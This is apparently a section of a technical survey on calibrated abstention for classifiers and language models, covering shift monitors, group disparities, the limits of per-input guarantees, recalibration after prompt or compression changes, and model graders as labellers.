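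Monitors that need no labels are faster, but they detect changes in the inputs or predictions rather than errors. Saeed and colleagues gave their models a stream of familiar questions followed by shifted ones. Monitors of unfamiliarity or estimated risk detected new tasks and new categories in 97% to 100% of streams, within about 13 questions. They almost never detected a change in class frequencies, because each question still looked normal. A test that compared the frequencies of the predicted classes with their usual values detected 95% to 99% of these changes, after about 36 questions. It also gave false alarms in 6% to 10% of unchanged streams, against a target of 5%.

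A harmless change may set off such an alarm. In these experiments, the changed class frequencies did not lower the models' accuracy. An alarm also gives no guidance on how to respond. Saeed and colleagues switched to a stricter threshold after each alarm. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, this reduced the share of streams that broke the 10% limit from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On one dataset the share rose from 20% to 38%, because the stricter threshold reduced the number of answers without making them safer.

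### Groups with a worse error rate than the average

A guarantee can hold overall and still fail for some of the people it covers. In the reweighting example, the selective error on the original mix was 4.1%, within a 5% limit, but it was 2% for easy cases and 20% for hard ones. If the hard cases all came from one hospital, one in five of the answers its patients received would be wrong.

Abstention can widen such gaps. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five datasets in which models rely on misleading cues. For example, many patients with fluid around a lung have a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, who matter most because they may not have been treated yet.

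On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, lowering coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On CelebA, where the model identifies hair colour in photographs, abstention lowered accuracy in the worst group, because the model was more likely to be wrong in that group when it was more confident. Measuring confidence by dropout variance instead of the top probability gave similar results.

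Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence, given a minus sign if its answer is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins near zero. If a group's margins follow a bell curve centred above zero, this removes a larger share of the errors than of the right answers, and accuracy rises. If the centre is below zero, meaning the model gets most of the group wrong, accuracy falls. When they trained models to have similar accuracy in every group before any abstention, abstention helped every group. That training requires a group label for every training example.

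Another approach is to set a separate threshold for each group. Salem and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with a 10% error limit. They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested on a mix in which half were hard. With one threshold for all questions, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix did not change. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, it never exceeded the limit.

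Defining difficulty by the model's own uncertainty score had exaggerated the effect. With another model's score, the single threshold failed in 31% of trials and the separate thresholds in 2%.

Salem and colleagues' full method also certifies thresholds for larger groups, which it uses when a small group has too few labels. It cut Qwen's coverage from 85% to 48% on the unchanged mix. When they set a single threshold to give the same low coverage, it protected the worst group just as well. Most of the added safety therefore came from answering fewer questions. The method contributes a way to determine how many fewer to answer, along with a guarantee for each group.

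Guarantees for many groups take many labels. Priye and colleagues calculate the number of answered calibration cases needed for an 80% chance of certifying a 10% error limit, at 95% confidence for all groups together:

| Groups | True selective error | Answered cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Fifty groups with a true error of 5% need 22,500 answered cases in total. A designer can merge groups so that fewer labels are needed, but a merged group may mean nothing to the people in it. When Priye and colleagues allowed merging only within the natural topics of one dataset, coverage fell by 17 to 25 percentage points.

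### No guarantee for every single input

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that exact guarantees limiting the error for each individual patient are impossible without assumptions about the distribution. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), only trivial prediction sets can satisfy such guarantees when inputs vary continuously.

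The same argument applies to abstention. Suppose a rule is guaranteed, for any population, to answer a particular input x wrongly with probability at most 5%. In some populations, the model is always wrong very close to x, in a region so small that the calibration set almost certainly contains no case from it. The calibration data then look the same as they would if the model were always right there, so the rule must treat x the same way in either case. The guarantee can hold only if the rule abstains on x for at least about 95% of calibration sets. This reasoning applies to every other input too, so the rule must abstain almost everywhere.

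If we assume that the probability of error changes only slowly between similar inputs, calibration cases similar to a new input x provide evidence about the probability of error at x. But someone has to decide which inputs count as similar, and no one can confirm that choice from the calibration data alone.

### Model and prompt updates

Designers often cause a shift themselves, for instance by retraining a model, which can change the scale of its variances.

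For a language model, a new prompt can be enough to create a mismatch between the calibration data and the cases met in use. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with one prompt, then reused that threshold with other prompts. The limit on selective error was again 10%.

| Prompt | Error, old threshold | Coverage | Error, new threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.3% | 87% | 7.3% | 87% |
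| Formal wording | 7.8% | 90% | 7.8% | 90% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% | 67% | 6.7% | 36% |

The formal prompt did not raise the error, but the reasoning prompt nearly tripled it. Coverage fell at the same time, so the system might have seemed more cautious. Without labelled answers, nobody could have known in advance which prompt would raise the error, so a designer should treat the old certificate as void after any change to the prompt.

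Compressing a model's weights to fewer bits is another common update. Salem and colleagues recalibrated at each level of compression, and average error stayed below 10% throughout. But coverage for Gemma-3-4B fell from 29% to 6% at the strongest compression. They did not reuse the old thresholds, so these results support recalibrating after compression.

Recalibration can also fail when labels are scarce. Saeed and colleagues trained their models further on new tasks, then certified new thresholds with 160 labelled cases per task. This worked well for one task, where the larger model answered 67% of cases with an error rate of 3.5%. On the financial tweets, it answered only 22 of 300 cases and got 6 of those wrong. The smaller model had an error rate of 11.6% on its original tasks, just above the limit.

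### When an automatic grader supplies the labels

Human labels are expensive, so designers increasingly use another model to grade the calibration answers. The guarantee then applies to the error rate as measured by that model, which may differ from the true error rate.

Goren and colleagues had a language model check claims against Wikipedia and compared its verdicts with human labels on 500 claims. Its precision was 92.2% and its recall 90.5%. If precision here refers to claims that the grader accepted, 7.8% of those were unsupported. Suppose a designer certifies that the grader rejects at most 5% of the system's answers. If the grader rejects exactly 5% and has the same precision on the rest, at least 95% × 7.8% = 7.4% of all the answers are wrong, even if every rejected answer was correct.

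Random grading errors tend to make a threshold too strict. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, coverage fell from 85% to 57% and breaches of the error limit disappeared. Most answers below the cut-off are right, so random flips add more apparent errors than they remove. A real grader's mistakes are less likely to be random. A grader trained on the same texts as the model may mark the model's confident errors as correct.

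A designer can account for this with a modest number of human checks. An answer is wrong only if the grader rejects it correctly or accepts it by mistake, so the selective error is at most the sum of two rates:

- the share of answers that the grader rejects;
- the share of accepted answers that are actually wrong.

To promise an error rate of at most 5% at 95% confidence, the designer could certify at most 3% for the first and 2% for the second, each at 97.5% confidence. The first needs only the grader. For the second, people must check a fresh random sample of accepted answers after the threshold is fixed, and 183 checks that find no mistake are enough. With a grader as unreliable as the one above, the second test would almost certainly fail.
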